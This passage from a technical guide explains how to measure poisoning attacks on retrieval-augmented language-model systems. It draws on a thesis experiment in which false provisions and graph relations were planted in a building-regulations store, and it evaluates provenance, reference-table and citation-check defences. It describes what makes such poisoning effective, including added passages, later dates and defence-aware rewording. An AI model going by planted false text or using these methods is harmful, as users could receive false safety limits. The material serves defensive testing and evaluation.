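- **Subtract the earlier errors.** Accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, a loss of 30 points.
- **Exclude the questions that the system got wrong before.** If 34 of the 80 correct answers became wrong, the rate is 34 / 80, or 42.5%.

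Subtraction gives a lower figure here because four of the 20 wrong answers became right, cancelling four of the losses. Exclusion is better for measuring how often an attack makes a right answer wrong, while subtraction measures the overall change that users would notice.

The choice of which questions to count can change which attack looks stronger. In Chen and colleagues' tests on HippoRAG 2, GragPoison scores 46.9% and PoisonedRAG 45.6% when all questions are counted. On only the questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack, GragPoison scores 41.5% and PoisonedRAG 42.6%. Both differences are small enough to be chance, so neither supports a ranking.

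Excluding questions that the system got wrong before the attack doesn't always lower the attack success rate. In Chen and colleagues' test of GraphRAG with local search, it raised CorruptRAG's rate on clinical questions from 34.2% to 46.3%. Perhaps the search found little for the excluded questions, and so missed the false text as well.

Answers also vary without an attack. In tests by He, results on 8 of 72 questions differed between batches after the system restarted. The tester should therefore run the unattacked system at least twice and count how many answers change from correct to wrong.

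### An experiment on building regulations

A master's thesis by He, dated November 2026, compares text and graph poisoning under the same scoring rule and tests every combination of three defences. The experiment uses a single LightRAG system, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash writing the answers, so the figures may not hold for other systems or models. It was pre-registered, with the predictions, tests and pass marks written down before the first attack.

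The store contained the UK government's Approved Documents, which give guidance on matters such as stair widths and fire resistance, and a companion manual. LightRAG extracted a graph of 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations from them. The test had 150 questions, each paired with a false value. Of these questions, 120 had numeric answers and 93 were about rules that protect life.

| Attack | Method |
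|---|---|
| Text poisoning | A copy of the question followed by an invented provision with the false value, as in PoisonedRAG |
| Graph poisoning | A false relation about where a provision applies, attached to an entity that also appears elsewhere in the regulations, modelled on GragPoison |
| Forged amendment | An invented notice that changes one value, tested on three provisions |
| Defence-aware attack | Three versions of the poison, each written to get past one defence |

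For text and graph poisoning, the attacker added five passages per question. The system answered each question three times, and an attack counted as a success only if it met the strict rule at least twice. Text poisoning succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions and graph poisoning on 22. The attacker had predicted that graph poisoning would succeed more often.

The way the scorer combines the three repeats has a large effect. All the figures below come from the same text-poisoning run.

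| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| The correct value is missing, whatever replaced it | 61% of answers |
| Strict success in at least one of three repeats | 38% of questions |
| Strict success, averaged over all repeats | 24% of answers |
| Strict success in at least two of three repeats | 22% of questions |
| Strict success in all three repeats | 13% of questions |

An attacker who needs only one engineer to receive a false limit might care most about the 38%.

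Attacks also succeeded more often when the attacker planted more passages. With one passage per question, the answers cited it every time, but the average success rate was only 13%. With five passages, the attacker's share of the cited sources rose from about 22% to 42%, and the success rate rose to 24%. Since the single passage was already cited every time, the increase did not come from the search starting to find the attacker's text. A test with one false document can therefore show that an attack is possible but underestimate how well it would work with several.

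No version of the attack success rate measures harm. In tests by He on 127 questions, one false value loosened the rule and another tightened it, and each kind succeeded 18.1% of the time. For Pump P4, the looser value might be a false limit of 16 bar and the tighter one 4 bar, which would do very different harm. Users also can't rely on tone to detect false answers. Poisoning lowered accuracy by 21.6 points but lowered the share of answers in firm language, such as "must", by only 4.3 points.

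### How certain is the difference between 33 and 22?

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit an observed count reasonably well. For k successes on n questions, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, one standard formula (Wilson's) is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The rate for text poisoning is 22.0% (33 of 150), with an interval from 16.1% to 29.3%. The rate for graph poisoning is 14.7% (22 of 150), with an interval from 9.9% to 21.2%. Both attacks targeted the same questions, so the results are paired and the right comparison is question by question. The overlap between the two intervals doesn't settle that comparison.

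| | Graph poisoning succeeded | Graph poisoning failed |
|---|---|---|
| Text poisoning succeeded | 13 | 20 |
| Text poisoning failed | 9 | 108 |

On 121 questions both attacks had the same result, so only the other 29 help to separate them. If b is 20 and c is 9, the difference and its approximate interval are:

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives 7.3 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 14.3, but the approximation is rough because so few questions had differing results. If each of those 29 questions were a fair coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 9, in either direction, would occur about 6% of the time. The experiment therefore does not support the prediction that graph poisoning is stronger, and it gives only borderline evidence that graph poisoning is weaker.

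Some questions also depend on the same provision, so they are not fully independent. When He grouped related questions, the interval for text poisoning was similar, at 15.0% to 28.8%.

### Why other studies found graph attacks stronger

Liang et al. and Chen et al. both found that GragPoison beat PoisonedRAG on LightRAG, which He also used. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results.

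| | Liang and colleagues | He |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for the graph attack | At least eight short texts per false relation, each relation serving two or three questions | Five passages per question |
| Wording of the graph attack | A later date, a denial of the old fact and a reason | A claim about where a provision applies, with no later date |
| Corpus | General, geographic, medical and cyber-security text, with at most about 1.5 relations per entity | Building regulations, with about 1.9 relations per entity |
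| Questions | Need two linked facts | Ask what a particular provision requires |
| Success | Any wrong answer | The strict rule |
| Answering model | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |

Differences in scoring explain much of the gap between the headline figures, but probably not why the studies rank text and graph poisoning in opposite orders. The measure in He's study counts answers that lack the correct value, which is close to counting any wrong answer. On that measure, text poisoning had similar success in both studies, with 61% in He's tests and 57% to 63% in those of Liang and colleagues. Graph poisoning reached only 51% in He's tests, far below GragPoison's results on LightRAG. Chen and colleagues also required the model to give the attacker's chosen answer, and GragPoison still came out ahead.

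The wording of the attack is a more likely cause. A later date was GragPoison's most effective device, but He deliberately left it out to keep graph poisoning separate from the forged amendments. Adding the date might not have raised the strict rate much, though, because the forged amendments show that a model may keep the old value as history. A fair rerun would add the date and count answers that present the false value as current.

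Graph poisoning may also work better when target questions share entities or relations. GragPoison benefits from false relations that each serve several questions. In He's tests, graph poisoning trailed text poisoning by 3.3 points when the targets shared an entity and by 8.4 points when they did not. This is consistent with the explanation, but the numbers are too small to confirm it.

### When a success rate of zero means refusal

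Suppose a team asks two defended systems the same 100 poisoned questions.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25 | 88 |
| The attacker's answer | 0 | 4 |
| Other wrong answers | 0 | 8 |
| Refusals | 75 | 0 |
| ASR | 0% | 4% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 100% | 88% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 25% | 88% |

System A has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero and every answer it gives is correct, but it answers only a quarter of the questions. For a pressure limit, refusing is safer than answering 16 bar, so the team can't choose System B on its accuracy alone. The team also needs to know how often System A refuses when there is no attack, because if it still refuses about 75 questions in 100, it isn't detecting the poison.

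Real versions of both systems appear in He's results. The experiment used three defences from the last section: a filter that scores passages mainly by provenance, a reference table of approved values, and a citation check that withholds unsupported answers. It tested all eight on/off combinations of these defences against graph poisoning, using 72 poisoned and 78 clean questions.

| Defences switched on | ASR | Poisoned questions refused | Correct, all poisoned questions | Correct, clean questions |
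|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Provenance filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Reference table | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Citation check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Filter and table | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Filter and citation check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |
| Table and citation check | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% | 17.9% |
| All three | 0% | 79.6% | 16.7% | About 26% |

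(The last figure follows from the thesis's overall totals and counts single answers. The others in that column count a question as correct if at least two of three answers were.)

The pass mark, which He set in advance, was an attack success rate of at most 10% and at most half the undefended rate (7.9%). Every combination passed except the reference table alone. But the combinations with the citation check refused 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions and lost 58 to 74 percentage points of accuracy on clean ones. They also answered fewer poisoned questions correctly than the undefended system did.

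With all three defences on, the citation check withheld answers to 73% of clean questions, nearly as many as for poisoned ones. It withheld answers only because it couldn't confirm them, and never found a source that contradicted one. LightRAG's whole-file citations hampered the checker, so the result shows that this installation of the check failed, not that every citation check would.

How much one defence helps also depends on which others are on. The provenance filter raised accuracy on poisoned questions by 43.5 points on its own but by only 14.8 when the citation check was already on, because the check still withheld correct answers. A vendor who claims that a filter "adds 43 points" should state which other defences were on. The reference table changed accuracy by less than 3 points in every combination, less than the variation between repeated runs of the undefended system.

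### Measuring the cost and reach of the filter

The filter did not reduce accuracy on clean questions when it used LightRAG's local graph search to look for unusual passages, but it reduced accuracy by 32 points when it used the global search. Even the local-search result passed only narrowly. Chance could have hidden a loss, so He had required the 95% lower bound on the change in accuracy to stay above −5 points. The bound was −4.64 points, a margin of 0.36 points, which is about half of what one question contributes to the score in a set of 150. A team that reads only "provenance filtering has no measurable cost" could install the global-search version and make its system much less accurate.

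The filter's results also show that counting cited passages can miss part of an attack. Without the filter, answers cited 97% of the passages that the attacker had planted for each question. With it, they cited none, yet a few still gave the attacker's value. Ordinary error is an unlikely explanation, because none of 450 answers from the unpoisoned store had met the strict rule. The unregistered text could still reach the prompt through LightRAG's merged descriptions of entities and relations, as the last section explained, and the count didn't include those. For Pump P4, a tester should search the whole prompt for the false value, including every description and summary.

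### Answers and documents that a defence makes worse

Counting only the attacks that a defence stopped can also be misleading. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) compares answers to the same questions with and without a defence, and finds that a defence can remove the attacker's answer from some questions while introducing it on others. Suppose 30 of 100 answers give a false limit without a defence. If the defence corrects 20 of these but causes 8 new ones, it has prevented two-thirds of the original false answers, but the total has fallen only to 18. The team should report how many false answers the defence corrected, how many it caused and how many there were in total with the defence in place.

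Scoring a defence that rejects suspicious documents requires counting the harmless documents it rejects, because a filter that blocks everything misses no poison. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) compares ten defences on the same set of documents and finds that those with a near-zero miss rate differ by a factor of more than 100 in how much harmless text they block. The paper therefore also compares miss rates with every defence set to block 5% of harmless text. One defence, DRS, missed 70% of the poison while blocking 3.5% of harmless text. An earlier draft reported a near-zero miss rate for DRS because it used a faulty reimplementation that blocked most of the harmless text.

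A detector may also learn to recognise how one attack is written. PoisonedRAG puts a copy of the question in front of each false passage, so a filter could score well just by looking for copied questions. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* tests for this by deleting only the copied question. A maintenance team can do the same with its own test documents.

### An attacker who knows the defence

A defence that stops earlier attacks may fail once an attacker learns how it works. One attacker wrote a different version of the poison for each defence. One version improved the scores that the provenance filter reads, one changed values that the reference table didn't cover, and one put a supporting sentence next to the false claim to pass the citation check.

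With all three defences on, none of the attacks written to get past a particular defence did better than ordinary graph poisoning. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the filter removed every planted passage and so the test couldn't establish whether the other two defences would have held. When the citation check was tested alone, it let through 5 of 213 answers under ordinary poisoning, 17 under the attack written to get past it, and 18 under the attack written for the filter, which was switched off. The increase from 5 to 17 therefore doesn't show that the attacker's knowledge of the check helped.

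The attacker also had only one attempt. He had planned to let the attack program revise its text using the checker's verdicts, but never connected that step. The filter left one route open, the graph descriptions. He discovered this gap only after these tests had run, so no version of the attack targeted it. A stronger test would give the attacker a diagram of the system, a copy to practise on, a fixed number of attempts and a choice of route.

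### What a test report should contain

The table lists the minimum that a reader needs to judge a claim about an attack or a defence.

| Report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The system, its search settings and the exact model, with dates | A provider can change the model behind an unchanged name, as He's did in September 2026 |
| The size of the store and the links per entity | An attack that works on a sparse graph may need far more text on a dense one |
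| What the attacker could see and change, and how many texts they added per question | Success can rise with the number of texts |
| The scoring rule, with sample answers, and a second scorer's verdict on some of them | The same answers can give rates from 13% to 61% |
| Results without an attack, from at least two runs | Some answers are wrong, or change, without any attack |
| Counts as well as percentages, with intervals, and question-by-question results when two attacks share questions | 33 against 22 looks more decisive than it is |
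| Refusals, on poisoned and clean questions separately | An ASR of zero can mean that the system has stopped answering |
| Correct answers as a share of all questions, poisoned and clean | Accuracy on answered questions alone hides refusals |
| Harmless documents or facts rejected | A filter that blocks everything misses no poison |
| Where the false text went: graph, search results, full prompt, answer | A count of passages misses text in descriptions and summaries |
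| Results for every combination of defences | One defence can cancel the benefit of another |
| Results against an attacker who knows the defence, with their access and number of attempts | A fixed attack tests only what the defenders expected |
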